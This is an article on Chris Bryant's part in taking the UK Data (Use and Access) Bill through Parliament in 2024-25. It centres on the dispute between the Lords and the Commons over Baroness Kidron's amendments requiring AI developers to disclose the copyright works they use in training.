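# Chris Bryant and the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, 2024 to 2025

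## The Bill, UK copyright law and Bryant's two ministerial posts

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a United Kingdom statute on data sharing, digital identity and data protection. The Labour government introduced it as a bill in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, in October 2024, and it became law on 19 June 2025. Sir Chris Bryant, a Labour MP who was then minister for both data and the creative industries, did most of the work of taking it through the elected House of Commons. The Bill originally had no copyright provisions. In January 2025 the Lords added rules on the use of copyright works to train artificial intelligence, and the two Houses argued over such rules until June.

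### What the Bill was for

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the junior minister who led for the government in the Lords, forecast that the Bill would generate £10 billion over ten years. Her speech of 19 November 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), goes through the Bill's eight parts in order. Part 1 provides for "smart data" schemes, in which a company securely passes a customer's records to another, authorised company at the customer's request. Banking already has such a scheme, which more than 11 million people were using by September 2024. Part 2 creates a register and a trust mark for digital verification services, which confirm people's identities online. Part 3 gives a legal basis to the National Underground Asset Register, a digital map of buried pipes and cables, and requires their owners to record them on it.

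Jones estimated that digital verification would bring gains of £4.3 billion over a decade and the underground map more than £400 million a year. If she counted both on the same basis as the total, they account for over £8 billion of the £10 billion.

The remaining parts of the Bill allow births and deaths to be recorded in digital registers. They give people a clearer right to know when a computer alone has made a significant decision about them, to challenge the decision and to have a human review it, and the human's involvement has to be meaningful. A new Information Commission replaces the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The Bill also provides for common standards for NHS computer systems, which Jones expected to save 140,000 hours of staff time a year, and for powers to preserve online data for coroners investigating the death of a child.

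### The Conservative bill and Bryant's part in opposing it

Much of the Bill came from earlier Conservative bills. The Conservatives introduced a Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in July 2022 and replaced it in March 2023 with a second version, which fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. Sir John Whittingdale, the minister who had taken that version through the Commons, told MPs in February 2025 that Labour's Bill bore "an extraordinary similarity" to his own. Labour had made changes, though. Jones said the government had removed measures that weakened organisations' duty to account for how they handle personal data.

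Stephanie Peacock handled the committee stage of the Conservative bill for Labour, and Bryant took over as shadow data minister in time for the debate of 29 November 2023. According to his speech in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, Whittingdale had told him two weeks earlier to expect only a few minor and technical amendments. The government tabled 240 amendments on the last available day, covering 156 pages, with 38 new clauses and two new schedules. Bryant moved to send the bill back to a Public Bill Committee, the small group of MPs that examines a bill clause by clause, and offered to finish the committee's work within a fortnight. "That is not scrutiny; it is a blank cheque," he said of holding only a single debate. He lost the vote by 275 to 209.

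The most contentious addition let the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to hand over data on benefit recipients' accounts without first suspecting the recipients of anything. Bryant called the power poorly drawn and pressed Whittingdale on whether it covered state pensioners, but he did not lead his party against it. The voting lists in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account by the data policy campaign group Connected by Data, show that only seven of the 52 MPs who opposed the power were Labour, and Labour abstained on the bill as a whole. Bryant had also welcomed the smart data schemes, the digital verification framework and the changes to the regulator, all of which came back in Labour's own Bill.

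Bryant's objections in 2023 were mostly about procedure and ministerial power. He complained more than once that the bill left too much to secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under an Act and that Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. As a minister, he later made the same complaint about the copyright clauses.

### Two departments, one question

Jones led on the Labour Bill in the Lords from October 2024. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened the first Commons debate on 12 February 2025 and led the round of 22 May, which Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) lists. Bryant handled most of the remaining Commons work. He closed the February debate, took the Bill through committee from 4 March, and spoke for the government again in May and June as the Lords sent the Bill back.

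Bryant was Minister for Data Protection and Telecoms at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Minister for Creative Industries, Arts and Tourism at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). "I am a DSIT Minister today," he told MPs in February, in a speech collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025). He then remarked that the debate felt very much like one he had answered a couple of weeks earlier in his other job. Before Bryant, Whittingdale (2023) also spoke as a minister of state in both departments, in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*.

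Both of Bryant's jobs involved the question of who may copy creative work. DSIT wanted AI companies to train their models in Britain, with easy access to good material. DCMS looked after industries that the government valued at £124.8 billion a year and that depend on charging for such material. Letting developers copy more without permission would weaken the bargaining position of writers and musicians, but requiring permission would raise developers' costs.

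As data minister, Bryant needed the Bill finished quickly. The European Union's decision to let personal data flow freely to the UK was due to expire later in 2025, and he told MPs that the EU would not comment on a bill "still in flight". But the main demand of the creative industries, for which he was also minister, was bound to slow the Bill down.

### Copyright law on AI training as it stood

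Copyright gives the owner of a book, a song or a photograph the right to decide who may copy it. Training an AI model normally involves copying, because the developer has to collect works and extract information from them. The developer therefore needs the owner's permission, usually a licence, unless an exception in the statute applies.

The most relevant exception covers text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material. The News Media Association, the newspaper publishers' trade body, noted in its *Response to the Data (Use and Access) Bill Committee's Call for Evidence* that the exception extends only to non-commercial research. A university team counting word patterns in Victorian and modern novels may be able to rely on it, but a company building a chatbot to sell cannot.

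Publishers thought that settled the matter, but the UK Government's consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described the law as disputed. Some developers claimed that existing exceptions protected them. The larger difficulty was that copyright law applies in the country where the copying happens. A company that copies a British novel onto a server in Virginia is subject to American law, and the government said that leading developers were training their models outside the UK.

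Kidron contested even that in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. She pointed to a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty claimed that a model becomes an infringing "article" when somebody brings it into the UK, wherever it was trained. The case was still before the courts while Parliament debated the Bill.

The government conceded that developers disclosed little about their sources and that creators often had no way of knowing whether their work was in a training dataset. This practical problem underlay both disputes, since a right to refuse permission is of little use to creators who cannot find out that a developer needed it.

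### The consultation's four options

The consultation opened on 17 December 2024, while the Bill was in the Lords, and closed on 25 February 2025. The UK Government put forward four options.

- Option 0 was to leave the law alone. Ministers said this would prolong the uncertainty for both sides.
- Option 1 was to strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in every case, with no escape for firms that trained abroad and sold in Britain. Ministers thought this would make the UK less competitive than the EU or the US, and might keep some of the most capable models off the British market.
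- Option 2 was a broad exception allowing data mining for any purpose, commercial training included, without permission. Singapore has one. Ministers expected it to hold back the creative industries and saw a possible conflict with international copyright treaties.
- Option 3 was an exception with a way out. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, unless the owner had reserved the rights in it, and they would have to be more open about what they used.

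The government preferred option 3, which resembles a 2019 EU rule. The government called the mechanism "rights reservation", while critics called it an opt-out. Ministers promised not to create the exception without the transparency measures. They dropped their preference for option 3 in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The consultation paper acknowledged limits to how owners can reserve their rights online. The most common way to keep a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) away from a website is a file named robots.txt. It works on whole sites, so it cannot protect one work and release another, and it does not let an owner allow a crawler for search but refuse it for AI training. Reserving rights on one copy of a work also has no effect on copies on other people's sites.

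### The Kidron clauses

On 28 January 2025, four weeks before the consultation closed, the Lords voted by 145 to 126 for amendments from Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner who sits in the Lords without a party (Press Gazette, *Lords amendments offer AI copyright protection for publishers*, 2025). The next day, Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI developers see push by UK lawmakers to curb web crawlers* that the government was almost certain to reverse the amendments. The Commons later removed them.

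The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2025) contains the wording of the five main provisions, which were clauses 135 to 139 in the Commons. Early commentary, such as HSF Kramer's *Data Use and Access Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025), numbers them 134 to 138. Under the first four, the Secretary of State "must by regulations" impose the rules on developers and must lay a draft before Parliament within six months of the Act. Developers would therefore have had no new duties on the day the Bill became law.

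Under clause 135, the regulations had to make operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models comply with UK copyright law if their services had links with the United Kingdom, wherever the copying took place. The test for such links came from the Online Safety Act 2023 and depended on whether a service had a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market. The duty covered every stage of a model's life, from data collection and training to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a finished system fetches fresh documents to help answer a question. Ministers could use the regulations to make any provision that would otherwise require an Act of Parliament.

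MPs disagreed over whether clause 135 changed the law or merely restated it. Whittingdale said Kidron's amendments put existing law in clear terms, and Bryant said they altered it. Bryant seems to have had the stronger argument on the territorial point. Even the News Media Association, which was campaigning for the clauses, wrote that they would keep the current framework and "expand it" to every generative model on the UK market. The clause was close in substance to option 1, which the government had just argued against.

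Clause 136 would have required operators of web crawlers to publish each crawler's name, the company responsible for it, its purposes, the companies receiving its data and a contact point for complaints. Operators would also have had to use separate crawlers for search, training and retrieval, and blocking one of them could not have made a site harder to find in search results. Newspapers cared a great deal about this last requirement. According to the News Media Association, Google used a single crawler both to list articles in its search engine and to feed the AI summaries above them, so a publisher could not refuse the summaries without disappearing from the search results.

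Clause 137 would have required developers to disclose the web addresses their crawlers had visited, the text and data used in training, how they had obtained it and over what period, and enough information to identify individual works, with monthly updates. In answer to the charge that disclosure would expose trade secrets, Kidron told MPs that owners would learn whether their own work had been used "and nothing else". Her text was looser. It called for publication in a form that copyright owners could consult on request, and how much anyone else could see would be set by regulations.

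Clause 138 made the data protection regulator responsible for enforcement. The regulator could have demanded information, inspected a company's compliance, ordered changes and imposed fines up to the higher limit in data protection law, which is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Copyright owners could also have sued for damages or an injunction when a developer failed to disclose. The clause covered only the transparency duties in clauses 136 and 137, so owners would still have had to bring their own claims for the copying itself. A companion amendment, clause 95(1), required the regulator's annual report to assess how well it was carrying out this enforcement role.

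Clause 139, the mildest, required the Secretary of State to review technical means of detecting and preventing unauthorised scraping, and to report and issue guidance within 18 months.

### What a novelist could do

Suppose a novelist who owns the copyright in her books finds that a commercial chatbot can summarise her least-known one chapter by chapter. This is weak evidence that the company copied the book, since the summary might come from reviews or a reading guide. She can ask the company, but existing law does not require it to tell her. A subject access request will not help, because it covers only the personal data an organisation holds about the person asking, and a novel is not personal data about its author. If she learns some other way that the book was copied, she then has to establish where. If it happened in Britain, she has a strong claim for infringement, though she must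 pay for the lawsuit and the company may argue that an exception applies. If it happened in California, the company will reply that UK law does not apply, and she may have to sue in an American court over whether the copying was "fair use".

With the Kidron clauses in force, she would have started with the developer's disclosures. She could have checked whether they identified her novel, when the company collected its data and from which addresses, including any pirate site. The News Media Association suggested that this could work like a subject access request, with the regulator stepping in only if the company refused, so she would not need a lawyer to ask. If the company refused, she could have complained to the regulator or sued over the refusal alone. Once she had her evidence, she could have used clause 135 to answer the point about California and asked for a licence fee with a credible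 threat to sue.

She would have had to wait, because an Act passed on 19 June 2025 would have set a 19 December deadline for draft regulations, which both Houses would then have had to approve. The clauses also did not specify whether developers had to account for datasets they had gathered years before, which might be the ones that mattered to an established novelist.

Under Option 3, she or her publisher would have needed to reserve the rights in her novel in a machine-readable form before the company copied it. If neither had done so, and the company had lawful access to the copy it used, the training would have been legal and she would have had no claim.

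## How the Bill passed: what the Lords added and the Commons removed

The Commons gave the Bill its second reading, the debate on its general principles, on 12 February 2025. Kyle opened for the government and Bryant closed. The Kidron clauses took up so much of the debate that Bryant ran out of time to answer Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, on scientific research, and wrote to her instead. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions tagged 'Data (Use and Access) Bill (2025)'* lists three accompanying motions that MPs agreed without a vote. One of them, a money resolution authorising spending under the Bill, caused an argument in May.

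The Public Bill Committee removed the Kidron clauses in March, with Bryant leading for the government. At report stage on 7 May, when the whole House can amend a bill, some MPs tried to restore them through new clauses 2 to 6. These new clauses, which Westminster Brief reproduces from Hansard, the official record of debates, repeat the Kidron clauses almost word for word. The MPs forced a vote on new clause 2, the counterpart of clause 135 on training abroad. They lost by 287 to 88, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025).

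MPs also voted against raising from 13 to 16 the age at which children can consent to social media companies processing their data, by 295 to 76 according to Beyond the Vote. A milder proposal to review that age lost more narrowly, by 292 to 159 according to TheyWorkForYou.

The government made its first concession on copyright the same day. Its new clauses required ministers to publish, within 12 months of the Bill becoming law, an economic impact assessment of the consultation's options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Two Commons select committees had pressed for the assessment in February. Bryant also amended the Bill's long title, the formal statement of what it covers. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) shows that he added works protected by copyright and the development of AI systems, without a vote. Ministers kept saying that the Bill had nothing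 to do with either, and Kyle told MPs on 22 May that it did not mention them, although by then it did.

### Deepfakes, research and sex data

The Lords took up the Commons' changes on 12 May, which began the ping-pong. Within a week the Houses had settled everything except copyright.

Intimate deepfakes caused the least trouble. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, wanted to make it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. Bryant said the offences would probably not have been in the Bill without her. In committee the government replaced the offence of asking for a deepfake with its own draft, which Bryant thought worked better in law. Owen then secured a requirement for the government to review how the "reasonable excuse" defence operates and report to Parliament, which the Commons accepted on 14 May.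 Labour had promised such a ban in its manifesto. The original Bill had not been about either deepfakes or copyright, but ministers were willing to widen it when they agreed with the addition.

There was concern that AI companies would call their work scientific research in order to reuse people's personal data. Viscount Colville's amendment 43B set a stricter test, requiring research to be creative, systematic and ethical. Bryant preferred the Bill's own test of whether an activity can reasonably count as scientific. He wondered whether a court would consider a study "creative" if it repeated somebody else's experiment. He also cited Lord Winston, the fertility doctor, who had argued that an ethics test might have stopped IVF because many people once thought it unethical.

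The Commons rejected 43B by 304 to 68, but Onwurah secured a ministerial assurance. She asked Bryant to confirm that the Bill did not let companies reuse personal data for AI. He agreed with a hand signal, and when she pointed out that Hansard does not record those, he said aloud that the Bill gave no blanket approval for training AI on personal data in the name of research. His statement mattered because the Lords' 1993 decision in *Pepper v Hart* lets courts use ministers' statements as evidence of what a law was meant to do. Jones repeated the assurance on 19 May and Colville dropped his amendment.

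Sex data was harder to settle. The Lords had originally required ministers to assess whether public bodies record personal attributes reliably before digital verification services rely on them. They had also voted by 120 to 105 for Lord Lucas's "data dictionary", a set of standard definitions, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Commons removed both. On 7 May MPs also rejected a Conservative clause on how public authorities record sex, by 363 to 97 on TheyWorkForYou's count. Five days later peers sent back narrower versions of the two Lords provisions, covering only sex. The new definition passed by 164 to 152, according to UK Parliament.

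Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman in the Commons, argued that public records confuse sex with gender identity, and that the verification system would spread the errors and indirectly introduce self-identification. Bryant replied that data protection law already requires data to be accurate for its purpose, so if a company asks to verify somebody's sex at birth, a public body must not answer with data that records gender more widely. The government also wanted to wait for the equalities regulator's guidance on the Supreme Court's recent ruling about the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act. The Commons rejected the two sets of amendments by 371 to 98 and 366 to 98. On 19 May Jones told peers that nobody could use the sex shown on a passport to prove biological sex, and the Conservatives dropped the matter.

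### Three amendments on copyright

On copyright, Kidron put forward three successive amendments, numbered 49B, 49D and 49F. Every vote below went in favour of the action listed.

| Date (2025) | House | Action | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Lords | Add 49B | 272–125 |
| 14 May | Commons (Bryant leading) | Reject 49B | 297–168 |
| 19 May | Lords | Propose 49D instead | 289–118 |
| 22 May | Commons (Kyle leading) | Reject 49D | 195–124 |
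| 2 June | Lords | Propose 49F instead | 242–116 |
| 3 June | Commons (Bryant leading) | Reject 49F | 317–185 |
| 4 June | Lords | Insist on 49F | 221–116 |
| 10 June | Commons (Bryant leading) | Insist on rejecting 49F and offer amendments in lieu | 304–189 |
| 11 June | Lords | Accept the amendments in lieu | Agreed |

Parallel Parliament reproduces Hansard's figures for 14 May, 19 May and 2 June. Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 206* (2025) gives the result of 22 May, and its *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) gives that of 3 June. The 4 June figures are in Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025). For 10 June, TheyWorkForYou lists 303 ayes rather than 304, but its totals can run slightly low. For example, it lists 286 votes against new clause 2, one fewer than Beyond the Vote.

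Amendment 49B kept the core of the Kidron clauses. Its text, in House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, required ministers to make regulations for companies that offer AI models to British users. The companies would have had to publish information about their training data, give copyright owners an effective way to identify all their works in it, and name their crawlers. Ministers could have set lighter requirements for small companies. The draft regulations were due within 12 months. The amendment used the investigation powers and fines that Part 1 of the Bill creates for smart data schemes to enforce the regulations. It dropped the attempt in clause 135 to apply UK copyright law to training abroad, and the requirement for separate search and AI crawlers. Spencer said his party had found Kidron's earlier versions too prescriptive but could support this one.

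Amendment 49D was shorter and looser. Ministers still had to make regulations requiring developers to tell copyright owners which of their works they had used and how they had obtained them. But provisions for enforcement were optional, and the rules on crawlers were gone. The draft regulations were now due six months after the government published its copyright report. Ministers had given themselves a year for the report, so Jones could tell peers that the amendment would have no effect for 18 months.

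Amendment 49F would have required a ministerial statement on matters such as the scale of unauthorised use of copyright works in AI and its effect on owners and developers. It would also have required the government to produce a draft bill, to a set timetable, with provisions on transparency and enforcement. Because 49F contained no disclosure rules and a draft bill is a text for consultation, developers would not have had to disclose anything until Parliament passed another Act. Kidron called the amendment a "just in case" and told peers that she would rather the government accepted 49D.

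### How financial privilege removed 49B and 49D

Kidron weakened her amendments partly because of financial privilege, which Bryant traced to Commons motions of 1671 and 1678. On 14 May, before MPs debated amendment 49B, the Deputy Speaker told them that it engaged financial privilege. The Chair rules on this on the advice of the clerks. Bryant explained that any rule needing a system of enforcement was likely to cost public money.

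MPs could still have accepted 49B despite the ruling, in which case the Chair would have recorded in the House's Journal that the Commons had waived its privilege. Bryant said the government did not think it right to waive privilege, and MPs voted the amendment down. The only reason the Commons gave the Lords was the standard one, that 49B "would involve charges on public funds". By convention, the Lords do not insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on this ground, but they may propose an alternative, so they proposed 49D.

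Peers had changed "must" to "may" on enforcement to remove the cost, but on 22 May the Chair ruled that 49D engaged privilege too. The Commons then defeated the amendment and gave the Lords the same one-sentence reason as before. In the debate, which Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reproduces, one MP protested that the amendment did not require the government to spend anything and that ministers were setting a worrying precedent by avoiding a debate on policy. The Deputy Speaker interrupted to say that the decision was the Chair's. She did not explain it, though a power to enforce could presumably still lead to spending. Kyle criticised 49D for having no enforcement powers, although peers had weakened enforcement to get round the rule about cost.

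In 49F, peers asked only for a statement and a draft bill, and this time the Commons had to give a substantive reason for its rejection. It called the proposed statement "unnecessary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Vaz (2025), a Labour MP's summary of the votes, also attributes the rejection of 49F to public cost, but that was the reason given for 49B and 49D, not 49F.

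Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party made the fullest objection to the procedure. He said on 14 May that he had never seen privilege invoked in this way in almost 25 years as an MP, and he suspected that the aim was to stop the Lords from sending the same amendment back. He also pointed out that the money resolution passed in February set no limit on spending. Bryant answered that the House, not the government, invoked privilege, through the Chair. He put off answering the point about the money resolution.

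His answer described the ruling accurately but didn't mention that MPs decide whether to waive privilege, or that he had asked them on the government's behalf not to do so.

MPs did discuss the substance of the Lords' amendments. Bryant took about twenty interventions on 14 May, most of them on copyright, and Onwurah complained that research had been squeezed out again. MPs discussed the substance less on 22 May, when the debate lasted an hour and Kyle spoke for 33 minutes of it. But the Lords never got a formal answer on the merits of 49B or 49D. Peers could meet the Commons' stated objection only by removing parts of their amendment to reduce its cost.

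### Concessions and the threat to the Bill

Ministers offered more at almost every round, though at first only in speeches. On 14 May Bryant promised two working parties, on transparency and on technical standards, once the Bill had passed. On 22 May Kyle said he regretted that the consultation had coincided with the Bill and that naming a preferred option had made him appear to take sides. He no longer believed that an opt-out could bring the two sides together.

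On 2 June Jones promised the copyright report and the impact assessment in nine months instead of 12, with a progress report after six months if they were not ready. The copyright report would also cover enforcement and models trained overseas, two subjects from Kidron's original clauses. Kidron welcomed the changes but thought them minor, and said she was hearing of them for the first time. The Commons had rejected 49D and offered nothing in its place, and Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked why a government looking for a compromise had returned the Bill without any proposal of its own.

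The government corrected this on 4 June, when Jones proposed the promises as amendments in lieu of 49F. The Lords insisted on 49F and never voted on her amendments.

The Lords had now insisted on 49F. If the Commons had insisted on rejecting it without offering an alternative, the Bill would have died through double insistence. On 10 June Bryant moved to insist on the rejection and, in the same motion, to write the promises into the Bill. The Lords could then accept his text without either House having to adopt the other's position. According to Westminster Brief, he warned that double insistence "would kill the Bill wherever the Bill had started", responding to some peers who had suggested that different rules applied to bills that begin in the Lords. He added that further delay would endanger the EU's decision on data flows.

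The danger was smaller than Bryant made it sound. He could have mentioned earlier in the same speech that he could count on the Conservative front bench in the Lords, which had said since 19 May that it would not prolong the dispute. He did quote Kidron's promise of 4 June to accept whatever the Commons decided and not to press her case again.

Bryant also offered to consult a cross-party group of MPs and peers. The invitation had reached the chairs of the two relevant select committees late on a Friday night, in an unmonitored inbox. He apologised after Dame Meg Hillier, a senior Labour backbencher, complained. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chairs the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, called the group "a distraction technique". The Liberal Democrats said the new amendments amounted to a saving of three months.

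Bryant also made a constitutional argument against the Lords. By tradition, they do not obstruct bills that a government has promised at an election. On 3 June, in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, he said that both main parties had gone into the 2024 election committed to bringing back a bill broadly like this one, and that neither had planned to include copyright. He cited two earlier bills that had gone through as many rounds between the Houses, on terrorism in 2004–05 and corporate manslaughter in 2006–07. He said the Lords had objected in both cases to something the government had put in, whereas now they were objecting to something it had left out.

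The difference is real, but it only partly supports Bryant's case. Kidron's amendments left every promised part of the Bill intact, and the government could have had those parts at once by accepting amendment 49F. His stronger argument was that the Lords should give way, because they had asked the elected House to think again several times and it had given the same answer each time.

The government lost five Lords votes on AI and copyright, counting the vote of 28 January. A *Guardian* report that Bryant quoted on 10 June used the same count when it referred to a "fifth defeat". Four of the five defeats came during ping-pong. Viscount Camrose, who led for the Conservatives in the Lords, called 2 June the third round, so he was evidently counting each time the Bill came back to the Lords. By that count, ping-pong had five rounds, on 12 May, 19 May, 2 June, 4 June and 11 June. Between those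 dates, the Commons considered four messages from the Lords.

In the last round, on 11 June, Jones asked the Lords to drop 49F and accept the Commons' amendments, in a motion printed in House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Lords agreed, and the Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June. It requires ministers to report on AI and copyright but does not require developers to disclose what they had used.

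## Bryant's case for keeping AI copyright out of the Bill, and the replies

On 14 May, in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, Bryant agreed with Polly Billington, a Labour backbencher, that without transparency the rest was "worth nothing". But he objected to legislating for it in this Bill, and to the way each Lords amendment tried to do so. Some of his objections were sound, but few of them applied to every version the Lords sent him.

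### A Bill on another subject

Bryant's simplest argument was that the Bill was about data and that nobody had planned to put copyright in it. At second reading on 12 February, he said the government wanted a debate on AI and copyright and had opened a consultation to start one, "but it feels odd to be doing a bit of that in this Bill" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*).

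Whittingdale agreed in the same debate that the subject was never meant to be in the Bill, but said he was glad it now was. The News Media Association objected that the original Bill was "silent" on what it considered the most pressing data policy issue. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer whom an MP quoted on 14 May, compared the Bill to a bus that the government should board instead of waiting several years for another. Even Kyle told MPs in February that the Bill was "the moment" to give both sides certainty, although he wanted the consultation to settle the details.

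The scope argument explains why ministers had no copyright clauses ready, but it is no reason to think that disclosure rules would work badly. Ministers also had not applied the argument to deepfakes.

### The government's own copyright clauses

On 14 May Steve Barclay, a Conservative, asked whether the Bill would deliver content credentials, which are labels that record who made a digital file and whether AI has altered it. Bryant answered that the government "have not introduced any provision relating to AI or copyright". He soon added that the Bill's only measures on the subject came from the Lords.

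A week earlier, Bryant had moved new clauses 16 and 17, on the economic impact assessment and the copyright report, and had amended the long title to mention copyright and AI. Jen Craft, a Labour MP who supported the new clauses, said on 7 May that they slightly broadened the Bill's scope, according to Parallel Parliament.

Bryant had not forgotten the new clauses, because later in the debate of 14 May he referred to "our amendment 16" and explained what it would require. He may have been thinking of the Bill as it stood in October 2024. On 10 June, in a debate also on Westminster Brief, he said that the Bill had not originally referred to copyright and that the government had tabled reporting duties later. More probably he meant provisions that change copyright law or bind AI developers, and the new clauses did neither because they placed duties only on the Secretary of State.

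Both readings make sense of his position, but what he told Barclay was still wrong as worded. New clause 17 is titled "Report on the use of copyright works in the development of AI systems".

The slip matters because after 7 May Bryant could no longer say that AI and copyright lay outside the Bill. He had to argue instead that rules for developers should wait until ministers had done more work.

### Legislating "in the round"

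Bryant argued in almost every debate that Parliament should deal with AI and copyright "in the round" and not piecemeal. He made this case most fully on 7 May, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He said that transparency rules without effective enforcement were "worse than useless", and that the Information Commissioner's Office had neither the skills nor the resources to enforce them. He also said that a list of the millions of web addresses a crawler had visited would be neither effective nor proportionate.

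On 3 June, in a debate on Westminster Brief, Bryant said that a prominent person in music had just told him in detail what transparency would require in music, and had said that publishing would be completely different.

He also listed questions that Kidron's amendments left open. One was whether a work made by AI has copyright and, if so, whether the model's developer or the person who wrote the prompt owns it. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copyright in machine-generated material, but Bryant said one could argue that British law had always presumed a human author. Another was whether to create personality rights, which would give performers control over imitations of themselves. Equity, the actors' union, was campaigning for these rights.

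Bryant's argument is strongest if the parts of the policy package depend on one another. He said licensing needs transparency, payment needs licensing, and good AI needs material somebody has paid for. In February he said he did not want to "sell the pass" on the whole package by taking too many steps early. He seems to have seen the eventual law as a bargain between two industries, in which an early concession to one side might make the rest harder to agree on.

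The Kidron clauses and new clause 5, their counterpart on 7 May, both provided for enforcement. Bryant criticised new clause 5 for choosing the wrong regulator, yet later in the same speech he told Jonathan Davies, a Labour MP, that "nobody has actually come up with a system that has an enforcement mechanism". He could fairly call the mechanism a poor one, but he was wrong to say that nobody had proposed one.

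Kidron had defended the choice of regulator in her evidence to the Public Bill Committee. She wrote that the Information Commissioner's Office had already consulted on AI training and web scraping in 2024, and that developers would find one regulator easier to deal with than two. She thought the cost was small compared with an industry worth £126 billion. The office's earlier work concerned personal data, so it did not prove expertise in copyright. But the office would have had to decide whether developers had made the required disclosures, not who owned a song or whether a developer had infringed the copyright in it, and checking disclosures is closer to what it already does. Extra staff could have met much of Bryant's objection.

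Bryant's complaint about enforcement changed as the amendments did. On 14 May he said that 49B mentioned enforcement but left the Secretary of State to design it, and that doing so in any other field would take a full Bill. On 3 June he asked MPs to imagine a transparency law with no enforcement, and companies that refused to comply. That would have been a good objection to 49D, which made enforcement optional, but MPs were debating 49F, which required the draft bill to include enforcement.

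Most of Bryant's other open questions, though real, have little to do with disclosure. A developer can say which songs it copied whether or not the songs its model produces have copyright, and Bryant never explained why disclosure had to wait until that question was settled. The differences between music, publishing and images were a better reason for care, though clause 137 would have let ministers set the form of disclosure by regulations, so they could have varied it by industry.

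On 10 June, Dinenage replied that the previous government had brought developers and the creative industries together, and "the AI companies walked away". Kyle called out that the Conservatives had cancelled the talks. Dinenage argued that delay helps developers who act in bad faith, because they can keep copying while talks continue. If so, putting off a disclosure duty weakened the creative industries' position in the negotiations Bryant wanted. Bryant had partly conceded this on 3 June, when he told her that the campaign she and others had led would help to make people engage.

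### Leaving the law to ministers

Flexible rules leave more for ministers to decide, and Bryant objected to that as well. In February he told Wishart that the Lords wanted ministers to "basically write the law in secondary legislation", a power that Wishart normally opposed. Parliament cannot amend such regulations, and on 3 June Bryant described the choice as "take it or leave it".

Wishart answered that he was not particularly averse to secondary legislation and that the clauses were already in the Bill ("we have got them"). This was politically sensible, since the alternative was to wait for a Bill that might never come. But it did not answer the constitutional objection, which was strong against clause 135 because that clause gave ministers sweeping powers.

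The objection is much weaker against the transparency clauses, which themselves set out the main duties and penalties. MPs could have amended these in committee. But the Lords had made 49B less prescriptive, so it left more of the design to ministers.

The government's own Bill also relied on regulations. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokeswoman, complained in February that clause 80 gave the Secretary of State considerable power to amend or set aside the safeguards on automated decisions. Bryant replied that the Bill required meaningful human involvement, but he did not offer to give up the power.

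On 3 June, Billington suggested a middle course. She asked why the government, if it was giving itself a duty to report on AI and copyright, should not also take a power to act on what it found. As a precedent she cited the "Napster clause", named after a service on which people shared music files without paying for them. She said that Lord Mandelson, then Business Secretary, had put the clause into the Digital Economy Bill when music piracy was spreading, and that it gave ministers a reserve power to act later if downloading began to hollow out the music industry. Wishart supported her and said that the provision had become law in the Digital Economy Act 2010.

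Bryant first replied that governments can always introduce legislation and that regulations cannot be amended. A week later, after spending part of the weekend reading the 2010 debates, he gave a longer answer, addressed to Wishart although Billington had raised the point. He said that the government of the time had published a White Paper, a formal statement of its plans, before it legislated. Large parts of the 2010 Bill were then dropped in the rush before that year's election, he said, and the next government never brought most of the Act into force because it was so controversial.

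Bryant's answer shows that a reserve power may achieve little, but it does not refute Billington's point that Parliament could create one. Her idea also met his main objection better than the Kidron clauses did, because ministers could have finished their reports and considered the subject as a whole before using the power. Parliament still could not have amended the regulations, but it could have limited that problem by writing the main duties into the Act. Bryant did not explore such a compromise.

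### Clear law and new law

Bryant repeatedly assured MPs that copyright law was clear and that the Bill would not change it. He was right that the Bill would not change the law, and he had good reason to say so, because news outlets had misreported the Bill. On 10 June he quoted a *Guardian* sentence that wrongly described it as an AI Bill that proposed letting technology companies use copyright material, and he said that the BBC's *Today* programme had apologised for repeating the error.

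Bryant's critics kept telling him that the law on scraping was certain, but they also wanted new law. On 7 May he said, "Those two things cannot be true at the same time."

Whittingdale said later that day that "we can enforce the law only if we know that it is being ...". A law can clearly prohibit something and still give the victim no way of finding out that it has been done. Tax law, for example, can be clear about what a shop owes, but Parliament still needs a separate rule that makes the shop keep accounts. A transparency duty belongs to the second of two categories that James Frith, a Labour MP, described on 10 June, when he asked ministers to say whether they wanted to reform copyright or something that "sits around copyright rather than within it".

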